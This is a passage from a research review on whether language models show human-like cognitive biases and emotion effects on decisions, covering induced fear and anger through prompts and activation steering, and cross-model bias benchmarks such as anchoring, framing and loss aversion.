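*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested how models treat hunger in a practical setting. Six models acted as assistants and decided whether a user should accept money in return for some discomfort. The researchers looked for the payment at which each model accepted half the time.

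| Model | Wait 60 minutes for an appointment | Wait 60 minutes for food |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €4.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €2.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €5.93 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €23.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €52.47 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | Under €0.10 |

Five of the six models set a price at least three times as high for waiting while hungry, so their prices apparently reflected the user's hunger. Prices for pain varied even more. For an electric shock at half the user's tolerance, the minimum price was between €1 and €5 for four models and about €149 for GPT-4o, while Mixtral rejected every offer.

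The user was hungry, not the model, so this does not test whether hunger makes a model harsher or more impatient. An experimenter could at most describe the model as hungry, which would test how it responds to that description.

Some models perform worse on very long inputs, which is partly why Yechiam and Tarabeih left Qwen out of an experiment with full research papers. This decline may look like fatigue, but running a fresh copy of the model on the same text would not improve performance the way rest does for a tired person.

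## Induced emotion: whether described feelings change a model's decisions

The sorting hypothesis predicts that prompting a model to act frightened or angry will not change its choices. The visible-in-text prediction is that fear will make the model more cautious and anger will make it more willing to take risks, as they do in people. Some researchers have found very large shifts and others almost none, and they induced the emotions in very different ways.

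### Three ways to induce an emotion

The simplest way to induce an emotion is to name it, for example by telling a model that it is afraid and then offering it a bet. If the model refuses a bet that it would otherwise take, it has connected the word "afraid" with caution. But in the human experiments, fear has no bearing on the bet, whereas for a model told to be afraid, acting afraid may be part of the task.

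An experimenter can convey anger without naming it by describing an unfair dismissal, then present the model with an unrelated decision. A shift in that decision would be harder to explain as obedience, because the experimenter didn't ask for one. The shift could still come from the events in the story rather than the emotion, since a model that has just read about unfairness may look for it elsewhere. The experimenter therefore needs several stories for each emotion, and neutral stories of the same length.

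Activation steering leaves the prompt alone. Researchers run fearful texts and comparison texts through the model, record its internal activations at some layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean activation for fearful texts − mean activation for comparison texts.

While the model processes the bet, researchers replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the model's choices shift, whatever distinguishes fearful text inside the model can also affect its choices. But the vector may contain more than fear, and a large enough vector in any direction will disturb a model. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. Such a model might gamble more only because it can no longer compare two sums of money. Adding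 random vectors of the same size is a useful control for this disruption.

### Anxious prompts and social bias

Early experiments used anxiety questionnaires. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023, revised 2024), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues gave a 21-item questionnaire to twelve models and kept the six whose answers stayed stable across reordered options and reworded items. They then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write texts of about 100 words, some about things that made them anxious and some about neutral facts. All six models scored higher for anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

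The team also put these texts before questions about social stereotypes. One question described a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asked which of them was not comfortable using the phone, where the correct answer is that there is no way to know. At the same questionnaire score, anxious texts raised the log-odds of a biased answer by 0.62 compared with no text, nearly doubling the odds, while neutral texts raised the log-odds by 0.71. Higher anxiety scores went with slightly more bias, so anxious content may have added something, but much of the increase seems to come from putting any text before the question.

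The scoring makes this more likely because naming either person counted as a biased answer, even the grandson, which goes against the stereotype. The test therefore partly measures a model's willingness to guess. Two of the six models, GPT-4 and Claude 1, did not become more biased as their anxiety scores rose. Both were released after the stereotype questions were published, and OpenAI has acknowledged that those questions got into GPT-4's training data.

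### Trauma stories and relaxation exercises

For *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a different questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. It averaged 30.8 without any story, which would indicate little or no anxiety in a person. After first-person accounts of traumatic events, the average was 67.8, ranging from 61.6 for a road accident to 77.2 for a military story. When a relaxation exercise followed the trauma story, the average fell to 44.4. The score fell furthest, to an average of 35.6, after an exercise that ChatGPT had written to suit chatbots.

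These are large changes, but GPT-4 made no decisions in this experiment. The story came directly before each statement, such as "I am tense", so a model that answered in the narrator's voice would get the same scores. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "state anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers.

Such answers can match what a model reads quite closely. In *Large Language Models have Chain-of-Affective*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 sad news items in a row to models from eight families. Depression scores rose, while scores for aggression and fear of other people's judgment stayed roughly flat. The models' knowledge and reasoning stayed largely intact, but their open-ended writing changed.

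A questionnaire can also miss an internal change. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a vector for pain into models with seven or eight billion parameters and asked about it in three different wordings. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, wording and strength, the models never named the state as pain. So a questionnaire score, whether high or normal, does not establish whether a model is in an unusual internal state. Even without induced emotion, the feelings that models reported to Marks and Vollberg did not reliably explain the models' choices, so choices are better evidence than reported feelings.

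### Fear in the prompt and fear in the activations

By 2024, Mozikov, Severin and colleagues had tested in *EAI* how emotional prompts affect models' decisions. They told models they were feeling anger, sadness, happiness, disgust or fear before giving them bargaining games and moral questions. Under negative emotions, two LLaMA-2 models tended to call any situation wrong, so they judged wrongdoing more accurately and innocent behavior less accurately. In the bargaining games, emotions changed GPT-3.5's decisions in ways that matched human behavior well in English but poorly in Russian. GigaChat, trained mainly in Russian, matched human behavior much better in Russian, which suggests that the models learned these shifts from text.

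Tak and colleagues compared prompting and steering on the same tasks, mostly with Qwen3-4B in reasoning mode. Their prompts used emotional characters and scenes to make the model simulate a named feeling. When the model chose between a sure sum and a gamble, prompts for fear, even mild fear, made it almost never gamble, however favourable the gamble was. Prompts for anger made it accept gambles worth less than the sure sum. For comparison, the threat of electric shocks lowered students' average investment by only four or five percentage points.

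Steering produced smaller changes that looked more human. A model steered towards fear gambled less, but it still gambled more as the odds improved, and a stronger vector made it gradually more cautious. These effects were less reliable than those of prompting.

The coin tosses with a possible loss show the same contrast. Under prompted fear, the model refused every bet, so its loss-aversion coefficient λ can't be determined. Any λ above 2.8 would explain refusing even the best bet, which offered a gain of $14 against a loss of $5. Steering raised the fixed premium the model required before it would risk any loss. Fear increases λ in people, so steering made the model more cautious about losses in a roughly similar way, but this is not clearly the same effect.

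| Effect of the emotion in people | Prompted emotion | Steered emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Fear reduces gambling | Almost no gambling | Smaller, graded reduction |
| Anger increases gambling | Accepts gambles worth less than the sure sum | Smaller, graded increase |
| Sadness weakens the preference for known odds | **Slightly stronger preference** | Weaker preference |
| Anger increases stereotyping | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
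| Anger reduces support for people on welfare | No consistent effect | **More support** |

Other results went in the same direction as in humans. Induced anger led the model to choose harsher punishments. Induced sadness and disgust each led it to reject more unfair offers, and sadness also led it to give away more money.

In the stereotyping test, the model read evidence balanced between guilt and innocence, plus one detail about the person's role or social category. Anger should have made the model rely more on that detail, but it didn't. Tak and colleagues suggest this is because anger makes people think less carefully, whereas reasoning mode makes a model deliberate in every condition. That is plausible, but it is also possible that post-training discourages stereotyping whatever the emotion, or that people write less often about anger leading to stereotypes than about fear leading to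 caution.

### Reasoning about an emotion and reasoning emotionally

The model's written reasoning may help explain why prompting and steering differ. After an emotional prompt, Qwen3 usually reasoned calmly and treated the emotion as a premise. In an illustration by Tak and colleagues, the model concludes that it should gamble, then adds, "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". They call this "thinking about emotion". After steering, the reasoning itself sounded frightened ("I'm shaking"), which they call "emotional thinking".

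They compare the two with rival theories of how people understand one another. One theory holds that we apply a folk theory of what emotions do, and the other that we simulate the other person's state and see what we would do in it. If the prompted model is applying a folk theory, its exaggerated response makes sense, because the rule that frightened people avoid risk does not specify how much risk they avoid. Nothing in that rule would limit the model to a drop of five percentage points.

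A frightened tone is weak evidence of a state that works like fear. Steering a model with a vector built from fearful text should make fearful words more likely, and because the model processes those words before it chooses, they alone could account for any change in its choices. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found that writing out reasoning increased the effect of steering in 18 of 23 models. In Qwen3's reasoning mode, longer reasoning came with more emotional words and larger changes in choices.

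### Emotion vectors and random vectors

Lin and colleagues also supply the control that steering experiments most need. They applied vectors for six emotions to small models playing seven economic games. One measure, the drift, is the average size of the change in a decision as a share of the possible range. The other counts changes in the direction expected from human studies as positive and changes in the opposite direction as negative:

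aligned drift = average of d · (choice with emotion − neutral choice) / range,

where d is +1 or −1 for the expected human direction, or 0 if there is none. The figures below are for models without written reasoning, in percent of the range.

| Model | Drift, emotion vectors | Drift, random vectors | Aligned drift, emotion vectors | Aligned drift, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7 | 23.8 | 7.4 | 0.1 |
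| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.3 | 21.1 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.8 | 23.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

Steering with random vectors changed the models' decisions as much as steering with emotion vectors did. Knowing that an emotion vector changed a model's choices is therefore of little use without knowing the direction of the change. In Llama and Qwen, only the emotion vectors produced a net shift in the direction seen in humans, which is modest evidence for a real emotional effect. In Gemma, the emotion vectors seem to have acted as noise.

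The vectors for fear in particular may also have been weak. The researchers steered one layer at a time in three Qwen2.5 models and asked each model which emotion it felt. At the lowest strength, "anger" became the favoured answer for 20 of the 88 layers and "fear" for none. Even at the best strength, "fear" was the favoured answer for only seven. This check is only indirect evidence about the game experiments, which steered a third of the layers at once, and self-reports can miss an injected state.

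The strength of a vector also matters. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* that changes in behaviour did not always grow steadily with the strength of the emotion. Researchers who test only one strength could miss an effect or get its direction wrong.

### An angry player and four decks

Ho and colleagues asked each model to invent a scene of about 100 words that would make it feel a given emotion. The scenes never named the emotion. In one scene for anger, an employer sarcastically dismisses a friend who has worked hard for months. The researchers inserted a scene into the conversation as the model's own answer to a question about how it was feeling, and then started a long game.

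The game was the Iowa Gambling Task, usually with treasure chests in place of decks. As in the human version, the two decks with larger payouts lose money over time and the two with smaller payouts make money. One deck of each kind has frequent small penalties, and the other has rare large ones. The player sees the gain and loss after every card. The standard score is

net score = cards from the good decks − cards from the bad decks,

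so a block of 20 cards can score anywhere from −20 to 20.

Three people who read 80 of the scenes identified the intended emotion 95 percent of the time on average. Models also rated the scenes for pleasantness and arousal, and their ratings of the angry scenes formed a compact group far from neutral. But the prompt instructed models to rate the emotion in the text and ignore their own, so this check confirms only that the scenes expressed anger. It does not show that a model was still in any corresponding state when it picked a card.

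The main comparison used four models, each in three versions. One version saw a list of its past results, one wrote a short line of reasoning before each choice, and one also kept brief notes on strategy. Each version played 18 games without an emotion and 18 with anger, with the same payoffs and deck orders. GPT-oss-20b with notes scored 7.67 over the first 40 cards without an emotion and 7.56 with anger. Two of the 48 comparisons of net scores and profits were statistically significant, while chance would produce 2.4 on average at the usual 5 percent threshold.

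Anger could still have had a small harmful effect. Llama-3.1-8B with notes made a profit of 33 percent in the neutral condition and 13 percent with anger, but 18 games were too few to tell this difference from chance. Over the first 40 cards, the average net score was lower with anger in nine of the 12 combinations of model and version, and higher in two.

Because anger had no clear average effect, Ho and colleagues looked for effects under particular conditions. When GPT-oss-20b had chosen badly in the first 20 rounds, it recovered less in the next 20 under induced anger, as if the penalties counted for less. The list-only version of Qwen2.5-7B settled on a deck, defined as picking the same one three times in a row, about 11 rounds sooner under induced anger. That result (p = 0.0003) would remain significant after correcting for all 12 combinations tested. But anger delayed settling in the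 list-only version of GPT-oss-20b, and early settling did not consistently lead to worse choices. These results are worth testing in a new experiment, but they don't establish a general effect of anger.

There is also no human benchmark for anger, because the human study that Ho and colleagues followed compared only happy and sad moods. In that study, happy people's gains rose more sharply than sad people's early in the game.

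### Emotions that belong to the user

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (April 2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put one emotional sentence from the user, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", before ordinary test questions. On school maths problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 was correct 94.97 percent of the time without the sentence and 94.62 to 95.42 percent with it, depending on the emotion. Rewording the problem had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 88.36 percent in the worst case. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or hurt.

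These tests have correct answers, so a change in attitude to risk would have little effect on the results. The emotion was also the user's, which gives the model no reason to calculate differently. The study shows that emotional wording rarely disrupts a model's reasoning, but such wording could still have large effects on choices that depend on preference.

Described emotions affect models' advice more than their arithmetic. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026), simulated users asked about risky plans, such as writing full-time on a side income of about $75 a month and six months' savings. When the user also expressed burnout and desperation, five of six commercial models became more likely to endorse a premature decision. The sixth, Claude Opus, showed no significant change.

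The models seem to have responded to the user's distress with sympathy or agreement. If the distress had affected them as fear affects people, they should have advised caution. The shift is also not necessarily a bias, since burnout is a reason to change jobs and the distress may therefore be relevant.

### Why the results disagree

Tak and colleagues found that prompted fear almost abolished gambling, while Ho and colleagues found that angry stories had no clear average effect. Only Tak's team named the emotion. Ho's models probably did recognise the anger, because they classified the emotion in the stories correctly 96 percent of the time. The weak result is more likely due to the stories not telling the models to act angry in the treasure-chest game, whereas Tak's prompts told them to simulate fear.

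The length of the task could matter just as much. In a single bet, the emotional text makes up a large part of what the model reads. In the card game, the model reads the story once and then sees dozens of results that give direct evidence about the decks. Consistent with this explanation, the clearest effects of anger appeared early, in how soon a model settled on a deck. But the two studies also differed in the emotion they emphasised, the models they tested and their use of reasoning, so comparing them cannot show which difference was responsible.

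An experiment could separate the first two explanations by testing one model on both a single bet and the card game, with each combination of task and prompt. The prompt would either name an emotion or tell a story. If the effect depends on naming the emotion, the prompt that names it should have a strong effect in both tasks. If the effect depends on the length of the task, both prompts should work for the single bet and their effects should fade during the game, but repeating the story every 20 cards should restore its effect.

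Neither explanation settles whether the model is playing a role. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities: a model may take on a role for one scene, as when a user asks it to be a pirate, or its ordinary assistant personality may itself be a character that training selected. The paper proposes testing for the one-scene role by checking whether the mechanisms active during explicit role-play are also active when a model expresses emotion unprompted. Even a question like "Which experience made you happier?" may invite role-play, because it presupposes that the model can be happy.

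Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play people with outdated beliefs, such as Aristotle. Prompting changed what the models asserted but barely affected their internal representation of what is true. Some kinds of further training changed that representation much more. The study tested beliefs, but its method could also apply to fear. If a model that expresses fear refuses a good bet while still representing it as the better option, it is probably role-playing the fear.

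### A feeling that leaves no trace in the text

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether an internal state can affect a choice without any change in the words. Valence is how good or bad a state is. They built a vector from passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and negative ones, such as dread and distress. They then told a model that it was visiting two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and had it write a few sentences about each visit. They did not steer the model at this stage.

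The next step uses the model's cache, where it stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed. The researchers ran the same conversation through the model again and added the vector only while it processed the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone it wanted to continue in. Every visible word was the same with and without steering, so only the cache could carry the effect. Their measure of preference was

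m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone),

and the effect of the hidden state is m with the steered cache minus m with an ordinary one.

More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, and more negative steering made it less likely. The effect was robust in five of seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Random vectors had much smaller effects that averaged close to zero. The text contained no instruction to feel anything, so obedience cannot explain the result. Words expressing fear in the model's own reasoning cannot explain it either.

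However, the vector seems to have marked the zone as good or bad rather than put the model in a mood. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, and the vector also changed the model's predictions about what someone who had visited neither zone would choose. Avoiding a place with bad associations is also not a bias, because the feeling concerns one of the options, whereas in the fear experiments on people the feeling was unrelated to the bet.

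Berg and Kaiser compared versions of OLMo-2-32B and found almost no effect in the base model and a small one after training on example responses. The effect grew mainly during training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If fear's effect on gambling develops in the same way, text alone may teach a model to recognise and describe emotions, while post-training connects them to its choices. That would support the sorting hypothesis, which is about what models learn from text, even though assistants show emotional effects. But preferring a zone is a different behaviour from gambling less when afraid, and a base model may also be worse at making a choice in this format.

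Prompted fear shifts a model's decisions in the same direction as human fear, but not by the same amount, and a model that was only describing frightened people would show the same shift. Steered fear is a better counterexample to the strict hypothesis because its effect varies with the strength of the steering and the prompt does not ask for fear. But the evidence comes mainly from one small assistant, and Lin and colleagues' results show how much a random vector could contribute to the effect.

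### An effect that few people write about

Fear and caution appear together so often in writing that a model could learn the connection without representing anything like fear. A better test would use an emotional effect that is real in people but rarely described. As the sum over bodily states in the third section shows, a model can match P(behaviour | trigger) separately for each familiar trigger and behaviour, or it could learn one internal state that helps to predict many behaviours. That state might then affect a behaviour that no text connects with the emotion.

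One possible case is the effect of sadness on choices between known and unknown odds. In an experiment, Baillon and colleagues (2016) found that sadness weakens people's usual preference for known odds. Few people would guess this, and many may believe that sad people avoid uncertainty.

| Explanation of emotional effects in models | Fear and gambling (often described) | Sadness and unknown odds (rarely described) |
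|---|---|---|
| None expected (sorting hypothesis) | No shift | No shift |
| Learned descriptions or role-play | Human direction | No shift, or the direction of popular belief |
| Internal state that works like the human emotion | Human direction | **Human direction** |

Tak and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. Prompting Qwen3 with sadness slightly strengthened its preference for known odds, while steering it towards sadness weakened that preference, which is the effect reported in people. This fits the idea that prompts draw on folk psychology and steering works differently. But Qwen3 already chose the known odds most of the time when neutral, so almost any disturbance would lower that share. The test therefore needs random vectors of the same strength as a control. The human effect also needs more replication before it can serve as a standard for models.

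Researchers should first ask the model, in a separate conversation, how sadness affects people's choices between known and unknown odds. Effects that the model predicts wrongly would be the most informative. Researchers could also count how often an open training corpus describes each effect. To run the test, they could steer the model while it processes neutral text and then switch the steering off, as Berg and Kaiser did, so that emotional words could not account for the effect. Running the test on both the base model and the assistant would show which stage of training produced any shift.

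Well-established effects tend to be widely documented in the training corpus, because every replication adds another paper. To avoid this problem, psychologists could invent a new task, measure how fear and sadness change people's choices in it, and withhold the results. They could then give the task to models trained before the experiment. If the models' choices shifted as people's did, in a direction the models had not predicted, the shift could not have come from a published account of the result.

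## Testing the prediction across many biases

So far, anchoring has appeared in nearly every model and loss aversion in few, which fits the sorting hypothesis. But researchers mostly tested anchoring with trivia questions and loss aversion with coin tosses, so the difference could come from the tests. To check the looser version of the hypothesis, that language-based biases are more common or stronger in models than body-based ones, researchers need to test many biases on the same models in the same way.

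### Thirty biases in managers' decisions

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias. They started from a list of 188 biases and kept mainly those discussed most often in management research. GPT-4o wrote 200 scenarios for the tests, such as a manager deciding whether to begin the last phase of a drug trial. Itzhak and colleagues later used the same tests in their cross-tuning experiment.

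Each test has a control prompt and a treatment prompt, and the model answers on a scale of 7 or 11 points. For most biases, the score is

score = k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers and k is +1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the human direction. The division makes scores hard to compare across biases. On the 7-point scale, the difference between answers of 1 and 2 gives a score of 0.5, while the difference between 6 and 7 gives only 0.14.

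The table shows the ten biases with the highest average scores. The last column provisionally sorts them by their cause in people, which Malberg and colleagues did not attempt.

| Bias | What people do | Average score | Provisional class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information bias | Seek information that cannot affect the decision | 0.54 | None |
| In-group bias | Favour their own group | 0.41 | None |
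| Survivorship bias | Draw conclusions from successes and overlook failures | 0.41 | None |
| Framing effect | Respond to the description instead of the facts | 0.41 | Language-based, but disputed |
| Anchoring | Move towards a number they have just seen | 0.39 | Language-based |
| Halo effect | Let one good quality improve their view of the others | 0.34 | Language-based |
| Loss aversion | Give losses more weight than gains | 0.33 | Body-based |
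| Hindsight bias | See an outcome as predictable once they know it | 0.33 | None |
| Bandwagon effect | Follow the majority | 0.33 | None |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Give immediate rewards too much weight | 0.24 | Body-based |

These averages include a baseline that answered at random, so they are about 5 percent too low, but this doesn't affect the ranking.

Loss aversion scored only slightly below anchoring on average, but it varied much more between models. Anchoring scores were at least 0.29 in 18 of the 20 models. Loss aversion scores were close to zero in four models, including Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and as high as 0.73 in another. GPT-4o scored 0.62 for loss aversion, although its choices in Yechiam and Tarabeih's coin tosses implied almost none. Whether a model shows loss aversion therefore appears to depend heavily on the test.

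All 30 biases appeared in at least some models. Averages were strongly negative only for status quo bias and the disposition effect, which is the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. In both cases, the models tended to choose change.

### Do the two classes differ?

The earlier table of predictions covers only five of these 30 biases, and three of the five (risky-choice framing, the endowment effect and status quo bias) have no agreed class. Comparing classes therefore requires sorting more biases by their usual explanations, which are weaker evidence than drug or lesion studies.

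On that basis, five biases are language-based: framing, anchoring, the halo effect, stereotyping, and availability (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind). Four are body-based: loss aversion, hyperbolic discounting, the disposition effect (which many researchers attribute to regret), and reactance (resistance to pressure that threatens one's freedom). The other 21 don't clearly fit either group.

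Malberg and colleagues list all 30 biases in order of average score. The language-based biases rank 4th, 5th, 6th, 17th and 19th, and the body-based ones 7th, 10th, 25th and 30th. One can compare the classes by pairing each language-based bias with each body-based one and counting how often the language-based bias ranks higher. If the classes did not differ, this would happen about half the time.

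| Sorting | Pairs in which the language-based bias ranks higher |
|---|---|
| As above | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Stereotyping left out | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Reactance and the disposition effect left out | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| In-group bias added to the body-based class | 16 of 25 (64%) |
| In-group bias added and framing moved to the body-based class | **12 of 24 (50%)** |

The first row favours the sorting hypothesis, but a random assignment of the nine labels would do at least as well about 10 percent of the time. Each change is also defensible. Post-training discourages stereotyping, so stereotyping's low rank is weak evidence of what models learn from text. People's loyalty to their own group may well be emotional, and nobody has settled what causes risky-choice framing. Treating those two biases as body-based removes the difference.

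### Eight biases in 45 models

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested fewer biases on more models in *The Bias is in the Details*. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios and collected more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models. They counted how often models gave the biased answer at five levels of detail in the prompt. The rates below are averages over those levels.

| Bias | Biased answers | Provisional class |
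|---|---|---|
| Representativeness (judging by resemblance to a type) | 53% | Language-based |
| Framing | 47% | Language-based, but disputed |
| Overattribution (blaming character instead of circumstances) | 43% | None |
| Prospect theory (avoiding a possible loss) | 40% | Body-based |
| Interpretation (reading an ambiguous event as good or bad) | 39% | Body-based |
| Anchoring | 37% | Language-based |
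| Availability | 17% | Language-based |
| Confirmation (favouring what one already believes) | 12% | None |

The two classes hardly differ here. Language-based biases average 39 percent and body-based biases average 40 percent. If framing is counted as body-based, the averages become 36 percent for language-based biases and 42 percent for body-based ones, the reverse of the order the sorting hypothesis predicts.

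However, these rates have no control condition, so they include answers that were biased or unbiased only by chance. In one example of interpretation bias, people laugh as you enter a room, and the model must call this good, bad or neither. Both "good" and "bad" count as biased, so a model that guessed at random would appear biased two thirds of the time. In one example of framing, the model chooses between two surgeons, and a random guess would appear biased half the time. If these examples are typical, the 39 percent rate for interpretation bias is lower than guessing would produce, and the 47 percent rate for framing is close to what guessing would produce.

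*CogBias* grouped biases into four families and measured them in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. One of the clearest effects was a preference for the first option in a list, which the models chose 77 to 79 percent of the time on opinion questions, compared with 36.8 percent by chance. The paper attributes this family of biases to training rather than to any human heuristic. In the family that reused Malberg and colleagues' tests, the biasing element shifted the answer by more than 10 percentage points in about 20 percent of cases. The two results use different measures, so they can't be compared to determine which bias is stronger.

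The study also built steering vectors from each family of biases and used them to reduce bias. A vector from one family worked about as well on the other families as on its own. Random vectors reduced bias almost as much. These results give little evidence that models handle different kinds of bias through separate mechanisms.

### When nearly every bias appears

The sorting hypothesis is useful only if it does better than the simpler prediction that every bias will appear. If we count a bias as present unless its average score is strongly negative, the simpler prediction is right for 28 of Malberg and colleagues' 30 biases. For the nine sorted biases, it is right eight times and the sorting hypothesis only six, because the hypothesis predicts that the four body-based biases will be absent, and three of them count as present.

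A stricter threshold changes the result. If a bias needs an average score of at least 0.30 to count, the sorting hypothesis is still right about six of the nine. Predicting that all are present is right about four, and predicting that all are absent is right about five. The human cause of a bias helps to predict its presence only to the extent that

P(present | language-based) ≠ P(present | body-based),

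and both probabilities depend on where researchers draw the line.

Detecting a realistic difference would also take many more biases. With the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference, the number needed in each class is roughly

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each class that appear in models. If 90 percent of language-based biases appeared and 60 percent of body-based ones, researchers would need about 29 of each. Asking more questions about the same nine biases would measure each one more precisely but would not enlarge this sample.

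The way researchers choose biases makes the problem worse. Malberg and colleagues dropped three biases because they found no way to test them in a language model. Knipper and colleagues excluded biases whose mechanisms seemed irrelevant to language models. Both choices are sensible for a study of how models behave at work, but they may remove the biases that a system without a body is most likely to lack. Either criterion would exclude a bias caused by hunger, for example.

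### Preferences and beliefs

Biases can also be sorted by whether they affect what people want or what they think is true. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models six classic questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each. They classed each answer as rational, human-like (the usual human mistake) or neither. The table shows how many questions each of the four large, advanced models answered mainly in a human-like way and how many it answered mainly rationally.

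| Model | Human-like on preferences (of 6) | Rational on beliefs (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older models did the reverse. Claude 2 gave mainly human-like answers to only one preference question, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mainly rational answers to only two belief questions. Across the four families, newer models were 27 percentage points more likely than older ones to give a human-like answer about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give a rational one about beliefs. Larger models were 24 points more likely than smaller ones to give a rational answer about beliefs. They were also 21 points more likely to give a human-like answer about preferences, but with only six questions this difference was not statistically significant.

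This is roughly the opposite of what the sorting hypothesis predicts. Loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting are among the preference questions, and anchoring is among the belief questions, so the large models kept more of the biases that bodily states may explain and lost more of the ones association may explain. In the two clearest cases, the averages across the four large models were almost equal, with 38.5 percent of answers human-like for loss aversion and 39 percent for anchoring. But the anchoring question comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, and a model that has learned the answer can give it without relying on the anchor.

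Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback may make models' preferences more human, while more data and computing power may help models find the correct answer to questions about beliefs. They did not test either conjecture, and all 12 of their models had received human feedback, so the study has no comparison group without it. *Instructed to Bias* gives some support to the first conjecture, because the version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback had the strongest certainty effect.

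A simpler explanation is that questions about beliefs have answers that a model can calculate or remember, while questions about preferences often don't. In one pair of preference questions, a person who has received $1,000 chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. A person who has received $2,000 chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. Most people take the certain gain but gamble on the loss. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in all 100 runs.

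The study treats only choosing the certain option in both cases as rational. But every option leaves the person with $1,500 on average. As in the disease problem, a slight effect of the wording can therefore determine every answer of a model that compares options only by expected money.

The improvement in beliefs is not only a matter of famous questions. In another task, models saw a chart of 40 values generated by

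xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where ρ is how strongly each value depends on the last and ε is random noise. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is. So did three smaller models, while the larger versions made roughly correct forecasts one step ahead. The numbers were newly simulated, so the models could not have memorised them. When the larger models forecast five steps ahead, however, they made the human mistake too.

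All of these models date from 2022 to 2024, and the trend in preferences may not have continued. Successive OpenAI models became less loss averse in Wang and colleagues' experiment, although the experiment's instruction to maximise points may have contributed.

### Model size and reasoning mode

In Knipper and colleagues' tests, model size predicted bias fairly well. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the share of biased answers fell from 57 percent in the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, to 31 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better.

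Malberg and colleagues found no clear link between bias and either model size or general capability. The studies may disagree because they measured bias differently, and neither measure separates bias from noise. When a test has no control condition, a weak model that guesses will often pick the biased answer, so some of the apparent fall in bias may be a rise in competence. Malberg and colleagues compared models by absolute scores, which count a shift in either direction. The random baseline scored 0.54, higher than any model, so inconsistent answers can also look like bias on this measure.

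Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces framing bias but not the other biases. Readers can use their scores to compare ordinary models with DeepSeek-R1 distillations of the same family and size.

| Family and size | Framing, ordinary | Framing, reasoning | All eight biases, ordinary | All eight biases, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 87% | 65% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 64% | 31% | 39% | 39% |
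| Qwen, 14 billion | 64% | 17% | 34% | 29% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 40% | 14% | 31% | 22% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 59% | 30% | 39% | 37% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 30% | 28% | 26% | 26% |

Framing bias fell in every pair. In all but the 32-billion pair, the other seven biases taken together got slightly worse. This pattern fits the earlier finding that reasoning helps when a calculation can answer the question. In the surgeon example, one surgeon has an 11 percent mortality rate and the other an 83 percent success rate, so one subtraction shows that the first is better.

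A model can do well overall without a reasoning mode, though. GPT-4.1, which has none, gave biased answers 18 percent of the time, the same rate as OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

Those two and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from early 2025, are among the newest models in these studies. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Jhang tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on anchoring, but testing one bias cannot show whether the classes differ.

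### How a test can create or hide a bias

The preference for the first option can distort a result in either direction. Suppose a model picks the first of two options 78 percent of the time, regardless of their content. It will look heavily biased if the test always lists the biased answer first, and resistant if the test always lists it last. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order in half of their tests, which balances out this error. But a model that always picks the first option gives the same answer to the control and treatment prompts, so it appears unbiased even if the wording would otherwise have influenced it.

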